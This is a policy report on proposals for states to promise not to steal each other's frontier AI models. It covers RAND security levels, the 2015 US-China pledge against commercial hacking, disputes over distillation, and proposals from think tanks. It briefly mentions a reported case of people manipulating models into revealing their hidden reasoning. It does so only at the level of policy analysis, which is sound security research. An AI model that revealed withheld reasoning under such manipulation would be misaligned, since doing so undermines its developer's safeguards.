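# Proposals for International Norms or Agreements Against Stealing Frontier AI Models

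## What would states be promising not to steal?

A no-theft commitment is a reciprocal promise by states not to steal one another's most capable artificial intelligence models. So far it is only an idea, which a few policy writers have proposed and experts from the United States and China have come close to in unofficial talks. An obvious precedent is the 2015 pledge by Barack Obama and Xi Jinping against cyber-enabled theft of intellectual property for commercial advantage.

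Under a no-theft commitment, governments would promise to restrain their own intelligence services and the hackers who work for them. The commitment would not bind criminal groups, terrorist groups or other non-state actors. A shared duty to guard models against criminals is a different commitment, which two rivals could accept in good faith while continuing to steal from each other.

### The model and its weights

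RAND (2024), an American research organisation, defines frontier models as those that match or exceed the most advanced models at the time of their development. A model that was at the frontier in 2024 is well behind it by late 2026, so states using this definition would have to decide whether protection lapses as a model ages or lasts as long as the owner keeps it secret.

A large language model begins as an architecture, a mathematical structure containing numbers that have not yet been set to useful values. Training adjusts those numbers using enormous quantities of text until the model predicts well. The finished numbers, called the model weights, hold what the model has learned. A frontier model's weights take up terabytes of storage, which is a lot to copy over a network unnoticed but would fit on a few hard drives. Copying weights or other secrets out of their owner's systems without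 permission is called exfiltration.

The weights are worth stealing because training a frontier model costs far more than running a stolen copy. RAND cited reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Whoever copies the weights avoids that expense, along with the work of collecting data and improving the training methods. According to RAND, the thief would still need the model's architecture, which the structure of the weights may reveal, and computing power to run the model, which RAND put at less than half a cent per thousand tokens (about 750 words).

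At that price, GPT-4's training bill would pay for more than 15 trillion tokens of output. The prices are two years old, and newer models that reason at length before answering use many more tokens. Even so, the cost of running a stolen model for a few hundred analysts should be a small concern for an intelligence service. But serving the public takes data centres full of advanced chips, which the thief would not get by stealing the model. In *Why Steal Model Weights?*, a short blog post he describes as hasty, Banerjee argues that a state like Russia could not undercut OpenAI by selling access to a stolen model, since it lacks the chips and the economies of scale. He makes an exception for a very good model that its owner had not yet released.

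A thief also escapes the owner's safeguards. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by an international group of experts, people who hold stolen weights would face none of the legal, commercial or reputational pressures that push companies to deploy their models safely. The owner cannot recall a stolen copy, so a no-theft commitment could prevent harm but could do little to undo it after a theft.

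A promise not to steal would protect only what a developer keeps private. Some developers publish their weights for anyone to download, and nobody can steal an open-weight model. RAND left such models out of its study because it saw no value in securing particular copies of them.

### Know-how, and abilities copied from outside

Weights are easier to describe as a target than training methods and code. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a RAND study by Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), examines the techniques and design know-how that make AI systems better. This knowledge is spread over source code, documents, messages, experimental systems and people's memories, and a few lines of code or a short conversation can be enough to pass some of it on.

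If a rival holds a copy of a laboratory's weights, the theft is fairly clear because the numbers match. Theft of a training trick is harder to show, because the rival's engineers may have found it themselves or heard it from a new colleague. A commitment that named "training secrets" would therefore cover something valuable that neither side could easily show the other had taken.

A developer can also copy a model's abilities without a break-in, through distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. This requires access to the model's answers but not its weights. Developers routinely distill their own models. For example, the Chinese company DeepSeek used distillation to pass reasoning abilities from its large R1 model to smaller ones, according to *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority*, an opinion piece in The Cipher Brief.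 Distilling someone else's model is contentious. US agencies accused six China-based firms of large-scale distillation in 2026, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026), and at least one prominent American commentator, quoted in Just Security, calls the practice theft.

Distillation mostly falls outside the definition of exfiltration above. OpenAI accused people affiliated with the Chinese start-up Moonshot AI of distilling its models, but said they had not broken its encryption or entered its databases, according to the Russian-language report *OpenAI заявила, что поймала китайский стартап Moonshot AI на дистилляции скрытых рассуждений* (2026). It said they had instead manipulated the models into showing reasoning that OpenAI normally hides from users. The distinction is somewhat unclear, because the hidden reasoning was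 a kind of secret and because RAND, in 2024, counted mimicry of a model among the risks to its weights. If a promise against "stealing models" did not mention distillation, each side could interpret "stealing" in its own way.

Chip smuggling and hiring are often discussed alongside model theft, but they are separate issues. A chip smuggler breaks the exporting country's trade controls to move a physical product that someone sold, and copies nothing. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) treats smuggling as a question of export compliance, to be addressed through reporting and audits of data centres. Smuggling and theft do reinforce each other, since stolen weights are more useful to a state with chips to run them. Engineers who change employers can usually take their skills and general knowledge with them legally, but taking the employer's files is theft.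 If a foreign government arranged that theft, a no-theft commitment ought to cover it even though no one hacked anything.

### The forms a promise can take

The least formal way for governments to make a promise is for each to announce separately what it will not do. George H. W. Bush and Mikhail Gorbachev did something like this in the autumn of 1991, when each announced cuts in short-range nuclear weapons without a treaty. Separate announcements are quick, and neither side has to agree to the other's wording. But the two sides may not promise the same thing.

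In a joint political pledge, such as the 2015 pledge, leaders agree on common language and jointly endorse it. The pledge creates no legal duty, but a government that breaks it gives the other side grounds for public complaint. A treaty is legally binding and can include definitions, inspections and a procedure for disputes. It is also slow to conclude. In the United States, a treaty needs the consent of two-thirds of the Senate, and its drafters would have to define a frontier model in terms that still made sense several years later.

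Any of these may help establish a norm, meaning a shared expectation about how states should behave, which need not be legally binding. Norms can survive a good deal of cheating, but they weaken when states cheat openly and nobody objects.

Ideas of this sort often appear first in Track II dialogues, in which unofficial experts from rival countries talk, often with their governments' knowledge. (Official diplomacy is Track I.) The classic example is the Pugwash conferences, which brought together scientists from both sides of the Cold War from 1957 onwards. Retired officials and scholars can try out wording that a serving diplomat could not, and report the reaction back home. A Track II statement in favour of protecting models is useful evidence that some well-connected people in both countries find the wording tolerable, but it does not commit either government.

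### How well laboratories guard their models

If laboratories could keep every foreign intelligence service out, a promise would add little. They cannot, by most accounts, including their own.

The usual yardstick comes from RAND's 2024 study, which drew on interviews with about thirty experts from government, the security industry and AI companies. The study sets out five security levels, each named for the attackers a system at that level should be able to stop.

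| Level | Attackers the system should stop |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs and untargeted mass attacks |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making opportunistic, moderate efforts |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates, terrorist organisations, industrial spies, disloyal insiders |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state hacking institutions |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states |

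A no-theft commitment mainly concerns the attackers in the bottom two rows of the table. RAND judged in 2024 that SL5 was not yet possible, and that reaching it would probably require help from the national security community. Its experts agreed about the lower levels but disagreed sharply about the upper ones. Some thought SL3 measures would hold against anybody, while others doubted any system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo, the lead author of the RAND levels, called for a national effort to reach SL5.

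Companies have promised less than that. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes the security standard that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, applied to its more dangerous systems at the time. The standard covered criminal groups, terrorists, corporate spies and employees, as well as state-sponsored programmes that used broad, untargeted techniques. It did not cover a government that targeted Anthropic specifically with a new method of attack, and the company wrote that it expected to need a higher standard.

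These are the company's own rules, and companies differ. *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025) found no shared standard among the leading American laboratories, whose published commitments were voluntary. It acknowledges that developers have strong reasons to protect their intellectual property and that many have the money and skill to do it. But security slows work down, and a laboratory in a race may spend less on it if it thinks its competitors are doing the same. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* likewise describes protection as uneven across the industry and possibly insufficient against sophisticated attackers.

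For *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked more than twenty leaders from industry, government and civil society what mattered most. A national strategy to deter states from stealing or sabotaging AI assets ranked first in importance. Several coauthors work for Irregular, which sells security services to AI laboratories, and they disclose that the firm could profit from some of the recommendations. But the paper's view that state threats exceed what any single company can handle is widely shared, including by people with no commercial interest in it.

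The most specific estimate, and the hardest to check, comes from the Financial Times, which reported in late 2026 that OpenAI and Anthropic stood at or just below level 3. It cited two unnamed people familiar with the matter, and Reuters could not verify the report, according to Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers*. In replies carried in *OpenAI και Anthropic*, from the Greek outlet Newsit, OpenAI pointed to its several layers of protection, and Anthropic accepted that it needs to invest more against advanced state threats. Neither reply settles the figure, though Anthropic's fits the estimate better than it fits a claim to be secure. Comparable public estimates for Chinese laboratories are hard to find, so it is unclear how secure the other side of a reciprocal agreement would be.

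Brass-Gershovich and colleagues conclude that guarding training know-how against the strongest states could mean isolated facilities, intensive vetting, and limits on travel and remote work. A credible promise not to steal that know-how would have some value to a laboratory facing these restrictions, though it is doubtful that any would relax its security on a rival government's word.

### Has a state already stolen one?

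As of December 2025, there was no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights by a state or anyone else, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. No government or laboratory appears to have confirmed one since. The *Financial Times* story of late 2026 was about models that were vulnerable to theft, not a confirmed theft.

This is consistent with RAND's 2024 remark that at least one of the most capable models of the day, and arguably two, had "irreversibly leaked". RAND based this remark on press coverage of a Meta model that appeared online in 2023 and of a leak that the French company Mistral confirmed in January 2024. It attributes neither leak to a government.

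Other confirmed or alleged breaches did not involve model weights. In 2023 an intruder got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and exposed details of how its systems were designed, and in 2024 US prosecutors charged a former Google employee with stealing AI trade secrets. The Cipher Brief mentions both. If the charge is true, the Google case is theft of know-how, which a promise limited to weights would not cover.

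*High-Risk AI Models Need Military-Grade Security* (Arnold, 2025) reports a stronger claim from Gladstone AI, an American firm that studied the laboratories from inside, that Chinese intelligence "probably" already has access to important secrets, including weights. Gladstone AI's claim is an inference from weak defences and a capable adversary. It may be correct, but the article gives no example of a stolen model. The lack of an example is only weak evidence that no model has been stolen, since many of the national security experts whom RAND interviewed said that the great majority of the top-level state operations they knew of had never become public. A state that had copied a frontier model would have strong reasons to keep it secret, and the victim might not know.

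## Would the 2015 US-China pledge against commercial hacking cover an AI model?

The 2015 pledge does not mention AI, but it would still cover a private laboratory's model if a foreign government hacked in and copied the weights to help one of its own companies. It would not apply if the government wanted the weights for its armed forces.

In *Chinese Acquisition of AI Technology*, testimony to a commission that advises the US Congress, Lohn (2026) recalled the Obama-Xi meeting that produced the pledge before turning to the theft of AI. Lohn, who works on AI and cybersecurity at Georgetown University, remembered optimism that China might give up hacking for commercial gain, and said he hears less of that optimism today. His recommendations concerned American law, security standards and enforcement, and he did not suggest extending the pledge to AI models.

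### How the two governments reached the pledge

By 2015 the United States had for years accused Chinese state-sponsored hackers of stealing commercial secrets worth hundreds of billions of dollars, as Burke (2021) recounts in *The Obama-Xi Summit and the Prospects for a Global Norm*. American officials accepted that governments spy on each other for national security, but objected to a government stealing from foreign companies to help its own. In May 2014 the Justice Department indicted five Chinese military officers. *Redline Drawn* (2016), a report by the American cybersecurity company FireEye, describes this as the first time the United States had charged foreign government personnel over commercial hacking. By August 2015 Washington was reportedly also preparing sanctions. On 16 September Obama called the alleged thefts "an act of aggression that has to stop", according to the Congressional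 Research Service's *Chinese President Xi's September 2015 State Visit*.

Xi came to Washington the following week, and the two presidents announced the pledge on 25 September. Kohne, Kho and Turetsky (2015) wrote in *China-U.S. Agreement on Cyber-Theft for Commercial Gain*, a law firm's commentary published that week, that American officials had struggled for years to get China to acknowledge that commercial hacking differed from ordinary espionage. China now accepted the distinction but still denied doing any such hacking.

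The White House's *FACT SHEET* (2015) on the state visit says that neither government "will conduct or knowingly support cyber-enabled theft of intellectual property", and it counts companies' trade secrets and other confidential information as intellectual property. The pledge prohibits such theft only when it is done "with the intent of providing competitive advantages to companies or commercial sectors". The same sentence appears in the *Outcome list of President Xi Jinping's state visit to the United States* (2015) from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, so the two sides at least published the same English text.

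### What each phrase does

"Conduct" covers what a government's own military units and intelligence services do. "Support" extends the promise to outsiders who work for them. FireEye described Chinese hackers as a mix of officials, contractors, patriotic volunteers and criminals, with varying degrees of state direction. A government that gave an outside group money, tools or targets would be supporting it.

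The word "knowingly" gives a government an excuse if it funds a contractor and avoids asking where the contractor gets its material. CNAS's *Careful what you wish for* (2018), a short piece from a Washington think tank, suggested that the word may have encouraged China to run operations it could more plausibly deny. Two months after the summit, the leaders of the Group of 20 large economies met in Antalya and adopted an almost identical sentence, which Burke quotes, with "conduct or support" but without "knowingly".

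Knowing about a theft is also different from supporting it. *AI rivalry hangs over Trump-Xi talks*, in The Straits Times, reported that the US agencies that accused six Chinese firms of distillation said the firms had acted "likely with Chinese government awareness". Even if the agencies are right and distillation counts as theft, awareness alone would not break the pledge.

Neither the fact sheet nor the outcome list defines "cyber-enabled". The term most naturally means that someone broke into a computer system, which would exclude the theft of a hard drive. It is less clear whether the term covers an insider who uploads files to a private account.

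The pledge's term "intellectual property" includes confidential business information, which plainly covers the weights of a company's unpublished model and any training methods it keeps to itself. This holds even if lawyers can argue about whether copyright protects a set of learned numbers. The term fits poorly when the owner is not a business. A model built by a military laboratory is a state secret, and stealing it would be traditional espionage.

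The intent clause narrows the pledge the most. Under it, the thief's purpose matters, whatever the thief takes. Burke points out that both leaders tacitly treated hacking for national security as expected behaviour, and that neither said where it ended and commercial hacking began.

### Four thefts of AI secrets

The table applies this wording to four ways in which a laboratory could lose its secrets.

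| Theft | Does the pledge prohibit it? | Deciding words |
|---|---|---|
| A military service copies weights for its own cyber unit | No | "with the intent of providing competitive advantages" |
| An intelligence service copies weights and hands them to a national company | Yes, if it meant to help the company | "with the intent of providing competitive advantages" |
| A criminal group sells weights to a company while the state looks away | No | "knowingly support" |
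| An employee carries training secrets out by hand | No, even if a foreign government arranged it | "cyber-enabled" |

**The military service.** States may have more reason to attempt this theft than any of the others. Lohn told the commission that leading models had begun to give a tactical advantage in cybersecurity. His example was Anthropic's Mythos, which outsiders could not try at the time. If China wanted to know what Mythos could do, he said, it would have to steal it. He added that companies building such systems hold backlogs of thousands of newly discovered software vulnerabilities, which would interest an intelligence service even if it had no use for the model.

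To cover this theft, an AI commitment would have to drop the intent clause and forbid each government to copy the other side's weights for any purpose. Breaches would be easier to prove, because matching weights would be enough evidence, whatever the thief's motive. But the US and China would both have to give up a kind of spying that they tacitly kept in 2015, and they probably would not have agreed to anything then without that exemption.

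The pledge was written for thefts in which an intelligence service steals something, such as a model's weights, and gives it to a company. An accused government could still say that it took the weights for its own analysts, a purpose the pledge allows, and thought of the company only later. It could also say that the company was building tools for the state. This second defence is quite plausible for AI. CNAS's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) reports that China's security apparatus has adopted models from DeepSeek and other commercial developers, and that a military unit responsible for psychological warfare against Taiwan has worked with a private firm on a system that runs on DeepSeek's technology.

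A frontier model is general-purpose, so one stolen copy can serve a company's customers and a military unit at the same time. The pledge does not address mixed motives. It is probably best read as prohibiting theft that is partly intended to help a company, though the accused government would surely disagree. FireEye faced the same difficulty with navigation technology, which could serve military, security or economic ends. Its analysts found such thefts hard to classify without seeing how the thief used the data.

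An agreement could prohibit governments from passing stolen weights to any company, whatever the intent behind the theft. States might accept this rule more readily than a ban on all copying, since it would let them continue military espionage. But they would find compliance harder to check, because the evidence would be in the company's data centres.

The pledge would not cover a state that merely ignores theft by a criminal group, because that state neither conducts nor supports the theft. Some news coverage made the pledge sound broader. *US and China agree to stop cyber-theft for profit* (2015) reported a promise not to "conduct or condone" such attacks, and a promise not to condone them would arguably have covered this case.

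In another paragraph of the fact sheet, each side agreed to cooperate, within its national laws, when the other asked it to investigate cybercrime, collect electronic evidence or curb malicious activity coming from its territory. The American government could therefore ask China to act against a gang that had sold an American model, and China could do the same for a Chinese model. A refusal would fall short of this commitment but would not break the promise on theft.

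Adding the word "tolerate" to an AI commitment would close the gap, but it would make each government responsible for every criminal on its territory. A narrower duty could begin once the victim's government has given notice and some evidence. The other government would then have to investigate and stop the buyer from using the weights. This is close to the shared duty to guard models against criminals. Drafters might do better putting it in a separate article, so that a dispute over one gang would not end the promise between the states.

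The pledge covers only cyber-enabled theft, so it would not apply to an engineer who walks out with a notebook or a drive, whoever sent them. The same day, the two governments published a less famous sentence that would cover an insider working for a foreign government. In the White House's *FACT SHEET* (2015) on economic relations, both countries affirm that states should not conduct or knowingly support "misappropriation of intellectual property" to give their companies an advantage. This sentence, which also appears in China's outcome list, is not limited to cyber-enabled theft. It is weaker than the pledge, however, because the governments affirmed what states "should not" do rather than what neither government "will" do.

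In the similar 2024 case against the former Google employee, prosecutors allege that the secrets went to two Chinese companies, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). That alone would not bring the theft under either sentence, since both would require a government to have directed or knowingly supported it. The economic fact sheet adds that companies, as well as states, should not use "illegal methods" for commercial gain, but that statement has even less force.

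The obvious change for an AI commitment is to replace the pledge's "cyber-enabled theft" with "theft by any means". Both governments have already accepted the narrower version. The drafters would then have to protect ordinary job changes, perhaps by covering files and documents but not what engineers remember. Engineers could still take a good deal of know-how to a new employer.

### What happened after 2015

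The best public figures come from FireEye, which reviewed the activity of 72 groups it suspected of operating from China or supporting Chinese state interests. Between early 2013 and mid-2016 it identified 262 successful intrusions by these groups, 182 of them into the networks of American organisations. The monthly count fell from more than 70 in April 2014 to fewer than five in May 2016, according to FCW's *Chinese cyber espionage drops steadily, report says* (2016). The number of groups also fell. FireEye tracked some 60 to 70 in 2013, and saw 13 break into corporate networks in the United States, Europe and Japan between September 2015 and June 2016.

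In Reuters' *Chinese Economic Cyber-Espionage Plummets in U.S.* (2016), security executives and advisers to the US government said that China appeared to be keeping its word. But FireEye dated the start of the decline to mid-2014, more than a year before the summit, which weakens the case that the pledge caused it. FireEye also noticed a further dip just before Xi's visit, which it thought China might have arranged to avoid embarrassment.

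FireEye preferred other explanations for the decline. Xi was bringing the military's hacking units under central control and cracking down on officials who used state resources for their own purposes, so some of the hacking that stopped may have been private business on the side. Researchers and journalists had exposed Chinese operations in detail since early 2013. The United States had begun to indict people and threaten sanctions, and the decline began soon after the indictments of May 2014. The pledge's effect is difficult to separate from that of American pressure, because the threat of sanctions helped produce the pledge. If American pressure caused most of the decline, a similar promise about AI might achieve little without comparable pressure.

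The hackers may also have become better at hiding, as Fortune's *Data Sheet* (2016) acknowledged, and FireEye could count only what it could see, mostly through its own customers. Some hackers also turned to targets in other countries. One group that had attacked several American victims until 2014 appears to have stopped, and then broke into organisations in Taiwan, India and Japan.

The figures also do not directly measure compliance. They include intrusions into government networks, which the pledge did not restrict, and do not show the intruders' motives. Laura Galante, FireEye's director of threat intelligence, told Fortune that it was difficult to know whether the remaining intruders worked for a state or had economic aims. In April and May 2016, for example, three groups broke into four companies that make semiconductors or the chemicals used to produce them, but FireEye did not see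 them take any data. Semiconductors have both commercial and military uses, so even a confirmed theft would have left the motive open to dispute.

In 2018, the CNAS piece similarly found fairly limited evidence of intrusions since 2015 that blatantly broke the agreement. Much of China's continuing activity used leeway in the wording. But in December 2018, US prosecutors charged two Chinese nationals with hacking technology service providers and their clients in association with China's Ministry of State Security, and the deputy attorney general said the activity violated China's commitment. In 2021, Burke wrote that the United States had accused China of breaching the understanding and that the understanding had eroded.

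The 2015 agreement gave no one the job of deciding whether such an accusation was right. It created a ministerial dialogue, to meet twice a year, and a hotline, but these were meant to handle requests for help over malicious cyber activity. Kohne and colleagues expected that American companies, forensic experts and intelligence agencies would judge China's conduct for themselves, and that the US government might keep its proof secret to protect its sources. An AI commitment could settle in advance what would count as evidence. The obvious choice is a comparison of the two models' weights, which would probably reveal a common origin even if the thief had trained the stolen model a little further. But that would require access to the suspect model, and its holder would have good reason to refuse.

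Burke gives several reasons for the erosion. China may never have meant to keep its word for long. Xi may have regarded the pledge as a personal understanding with Obama that lapsed when Donald Trump took office, which is a reason for a new pledge to name the states and set a renewal date. The Trump administration also began to treat economic security as part of national security. A government that takes this view can treat helping its companies as a matter of national security, and so use the exemption for national-security hacking to excuse almost any theft. Stealing AI models would be especially easy to excuse this way because both governments already describe AI as vital to their economies and armed forces.

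## Who has proposed a promise not to steal AI models, and in what terms?

Hardly anyone has explicitly proposed a promise not to steal AI models. In think-tank papers and strategy essays on AI from 2023 to 2026, the closest thing to an explicit proposal is the phrase "model theft" in a list of subjects on which the United States and China might agree. There may be other proposals that have attracted little attention. But writing about model theft is mostly addressed to the potential victims, and proposals for an agreement with China mostly leave theft out. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (2024), for example, includes a scenario in which a foreign state steals the weights of a powerful American model, but the paper is about how well the US government could detect and respond to such emergencies.

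### A red line on model theft

After Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Beijing in May 2026, China's foreign ministry confirmed that the two governments would hold talks on AI. Paul Triolo, an industry analyst, thought the talks could set up a "crisis management mechanism". The governments would "define red lines around AI-enabled cyber operations, biosecurity, autonomous military escalation, model theft" and the use of AI by third parties. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) quote him in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, a Brookings Institution commentary.

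A red line that two governments define together presumably applies to both. Triolo lists use by third parties separately, so by "model theft" he probably means theft by states. On this reading, he is proposing that both governments promise not to steal models, but the proposal is very thin. The list does not define a model, specify whether copying one for military use would count, or offer either side anything in return. A crisis mechanism also suggests that the governments would consult after a theft, which is a weaker commitment than promising not to steal.

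MacCarthy and Schonander think even this is too ambitious. They want technical experts from the two governments to meet regularly and compare how they test models and reduce risks. Red lines might follow once the two sides trust each other a little more, but for now they "should not aim at a binding treaty, or even shared norms".

They take this approach from Matt Sheehan, who wrote for the Carnegie Endowment (2026) that enforceable, mutually binding agreements are probably not possible right now. Sheehan prefers parallel action, in which each country reduces AI risks because doing so serves its own security, whatever the other does. Guarding one's own models fits this approach well, since a state benefits from keeping thieves out even if its rival is careless. But a promise not to steal fits badly, because a government that stopped stealing on its own would lose intelligence and gain no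 protection. Such a promise makes sense only if the other side makes it too, which may be why so few people have proposed one.

Another obstacle is that the agencies that steal models may not take part in the talks. According to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, a briefing on the planned talks, China's foreign ministry lacks the authority to direct the institutions that manage AI, including the armed forces. America's National Security Agency knows a great deal about AI but, as an intelligence organisation, is not an obvious participant in the early meetings. The briefing also lists Chinese theft of intellectual property and the distillation of American models among the reasons cyber issues are so sensitive. It suggests that the talks might make progress sooner on biological and nuclear risks, where neither country wants dangerous knowledge to reach others.

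### Promises to guard one's own models

The clearest proposal of this sort is in *Before parity*, an essay published by China Books Review in April 2026, the month before the summit. It proposes that the two governments declare a joint interest in denying non-state actors access to the most dangerous AI capabilities, partly through stronger safeguards in hardware. Only criminals, terrorists and other outsiders would lose anything by the declaration. The essay sets no security standard and no penalty for a government that guards its models poorly.

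Other texts suggest similar ideas in less detail. *Topics for Track IIs*, a list of subjects for unofficial talks from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), has a heading for "non-proliferation measures", which begins with sharing best practices. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) favours agreements that coordinate countries around shared interests such as non-proliferation. It also favours early agreements to avoid secrecy, because countries might otherwise suspect each other of running hidden AI projects. These aims are in some tension, because measures that keep thieves out of a laboratory can also hide its work from a rival government.

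Helping a rival guard its models carries risks. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) points out that a test of how well a model assists with hacking could also help someone train a model to hack. Research into how models work internally has also occasionally led to more efficient designs, which would help Chinese developers who are short of chips. Advice on securing servers probably carries less of this risk, but it would make Chinese laboratories harder for American intelligence to observe.

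### Access to Mythos in exchange for restraint

*Before parity* also contains the most concrete bargain in these proposals. It responds to Anthropic's announcement that Mythos was very good at finding weaknesses in software and that only selected institutions would have access to it. Anthropic's founder expected Chinese and open-source developers to reproduce these abilities within six to twelve months. *Before parity* argues that the United States should use that time to shape norms, on the assumption that China will catch up.

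Under the proposed bargain, the US and Chinese governments would negotiate a list of Chinese firms whose failure could damage the wider economy. Anthropic's engineers would run Mythos on these firms' code to look for vulnerabilities, and a token cap would limit use of the model. Institutions in allied countries would face fewer restrictions. In exchange, the United States would receive "Chinese restraint".

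The author does not define this restraint, but elsewhere in the essay the word refers to the release of new models. The proposal is to give defenders time to repair their systems when a model crosses a defined threshold of capability, with Beijing promising "the same restraint" if one of its own models overtook America's. China had no such model at the time, so this promise would not have constrained it immediately.

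The offer directly follows a passage about computer chips, which suggests that restraint could also mean not retaliating against export controls. The author expects Washington to tighten these controls and China to see this as a violation of what the two countries settled at their Busan summit in October 2025. The author also wants to link deeper engagement to "measurable shifts in China's cyber posture", so restraint could mean fewer intrusions into American infrastructure. Not retaliating is probably the best reading, given the offer's place in the essay, but the author may have had all of these meanings in mind.

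The terms do not mention theft. In the next paragraph the author writes, without offering evidence, that China is "undoubtedly directing the full force of its intelligence apparatus against Mythos", then turns to the danger of sabotage. The author seems to accept the spying as part of the rivalry and does not ask China to stop. A better "cyber posture" could include fewer attempts to break into laboratories, but American officials could not count attempts they failed to detect.

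A negotiator could add a promise not to steal models to the bargain, but it would be a poor trade for Chinese intelligence. Chinese firms would get safer software, which they may badly need, since the author thinks the government's surveillance demands have left major Chinese platforms unusually exposed. But tests run by Anthropic's own engineers would not help an intelligence service that wanted the weights to attack other countries or study the model closely. The United States would also lose leverage as the work went on, because it could stop further tests if it caught China stealing but could not undo earlier repairs.

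The offer soon became harder to make. MacCarthy and Schonander report that Anthropic's Project Glasswing, which gives outside organisations access to Mythos, had grown to 150 organisations in 15 countries, none of them Chinese. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had refused a Chinese think tank's request for access. In June the US government restricted foreign access to Anthropic's most capable models, and in mid-July it still limited Mythos 5 to approved American users. Triolo calls Chinese access "politically radioactive" in Washington, and MacCarthy and Schonander want to keep it off the agenda.

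### A joint laboratory

Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab*, propose removing the reason for theft instead of forbidding it. A model, like any software, costs almost nothing to copy, and one country's use of it does not interfere with another's. If the leading country shared its best model, they argue, the other would catch up at once, and neither would gain a decisive military advantage.

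They argue that a simple promise to share would not be credible, because either country could secretly develop a better model and hand over an inferior one. They therefore propose merging a leading laboratory from each country, and give OpenAI and DeepSeek as an example. Both governments would direct their AI investments to the new laboratory, so that it had the best researchers and the most computing power in the world. It would train one base model and adapt it into an American and a Chinese version. The two countries would also split the computing power for running models roughly equally.

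Under this arrangement, an American researcher who passes an idea to a Chinese colleague has done nothing wrong. Goldstein and Salib write that "leaks are a feature" between rival powers that need to advance together, although Silicon Valley companies see leaks to competitors as a problem.

The plan depends on the joint laboratory staying ahead of everyone else. Any outside company or hidden government project that overtook it would again have secrets worth stealing. Goldstein and Salib rely on money and talent to keep the laboratory in front, and do not describe inspections or a penalty for a country that cheats. The leading country would also have to give up its lead, which American politicians would find hard to accept if even supervised access to Mythos is unacceptable. A no-theft commitment would instead protect the leader's advantage, giving the country that is behind less reason to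 sign.

### Agreements that leave theft out

Most proposals for an AI agreement between the United States and China aim to prevent catastrophes that would hurt both countries, and deal with theft briefly if at all. Brundage and Werner (2025), in *America First Meets Safety First*, want a deal that keeps either side's systems from causing catastrophic harm, with commitments each side could verify, probably by tracking the use of computing power. They want the United States to reassure Beijing that it does not intend to undermine the Chinese government's authority. They also think China will build very powerful AI whatever Washington does, so a promise not to steal would delay this at most.

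Jason Hausenloy, in RealClearWire's *The AI Deal of the Century?* (2025), proposes a deal under which nobody builds superintelligence, meaning AI well beyond human abilities. He mentions trade secrets only as something the United States should protect in ordinary commercial competition, which the deal would not cover. He would enforce it through the threat of cyberattacks on data centres that break the rules. A general ban on hacking AI laboratories would prohibit such attacks, but a narrower ban on copying weights would not.

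*The Window Before the Workarounds* (2026), a China Focus student essay by Charlie Andrade, sets out three red lines for AI systems. No system should improve itself without human approval, help design weapons of mass destruction, or be able to carry out autonomous cyberattacks. The third would cover an AI agent that broke into a laboratory on its own, but not human hackers. Andrade also estimates that perhaps two dozen organisations hold all the weights at the true frontier. If so, a no-theft commitment could simply list the laboratories it protects.

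In September 2026, before the first round of talks, the Center for American Progress's *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) proposed five goals, none about theft. They included an emergency channel, a definition of a "genuine security threat" and a declaration that both countries should publish their research on keeping AI under human control. Publishing that research would leave less to steal, but the think tank wants only safety research published and says American laboratories have every right to guard the rest.

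The Center for American Progress also quotes Anthropic as believing that the world would benefit if the AI industry adopted a lawful and verifiable way to coordinate the pace of development. This mechanism would apply to companies, and in the quoted statement Anthropic does not ask rival states to do anything about theft.

Imran Khalid is openly sceptical about bringing theft into the U.S.-China talks. In *U.S.-China AI Security Talks Need Shared Rules Not Grievances*, Khalid (2026) treats the American charge that Chinese firms "effectively" stole models through distillation as a grievance that could ruin the meeting. He would rather the governments agreed which civilian infrastructure is off limits and what to do when an autonomous system acts without orders. Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, prioritise a standing channel with a narrow scope.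 If that scope were widened to include theft, a victim's government could use the channel to complain, but neither government would have promised not to steal models.

The table compares the main proposals, including those that leave theft out.

| Proposal | Date | Who is bound | What they would accept | Offered in return | Answer to a breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Triolo, quoted by MacCarthy and Schonander | By July 2026 | Both governments | Red lines, including one on model theft | Not stated | Crisis management, without details |
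| China Books Review | April 2026 | Both governments | No attacks on civilian infrastructure; time for defenders to catch up with new models | Supervised use of Mythos for some Chinese firms | Not stated, but deeper engagement depends on China's cyber conduct |
| Goldstein and Salib | April 2025 | Both governments | Putting their AI investment into one laboratory | A shared model and about half the computing power to run it | Not stated |
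| Brundage and Werner | April 2025 | Both governments | Safeguards against catastrophic harm | American reassurance about Beijing's authority | Not stated |
| Hausenloy, in RealClearWire | July 2025 | Every country | No superintelligence | Protection from a shared danger | Threat of cyberattacks on data centres |
| Andrade, in China Focus | 2026 | Laboratories in both countries | Tests against three red lines before release | The same limits on the other side | Not stated |
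| Center for American Progress | September 2026 | Both governments | Emergency channel; open safety research | The same from the other side | Not stated |

### Why theft matters: property, racing and spread

The oldest way to describe theft is as harm to the owner's property. The 2015 pledge described theft this way, and several American allies sought similar understandings with China in the following weeks, according to Burke's study for the Carnegie Endowment (2021). The Center for American Progress does the same when it refers to China's long record of appropriating foreign intellectual property to help its own companies.

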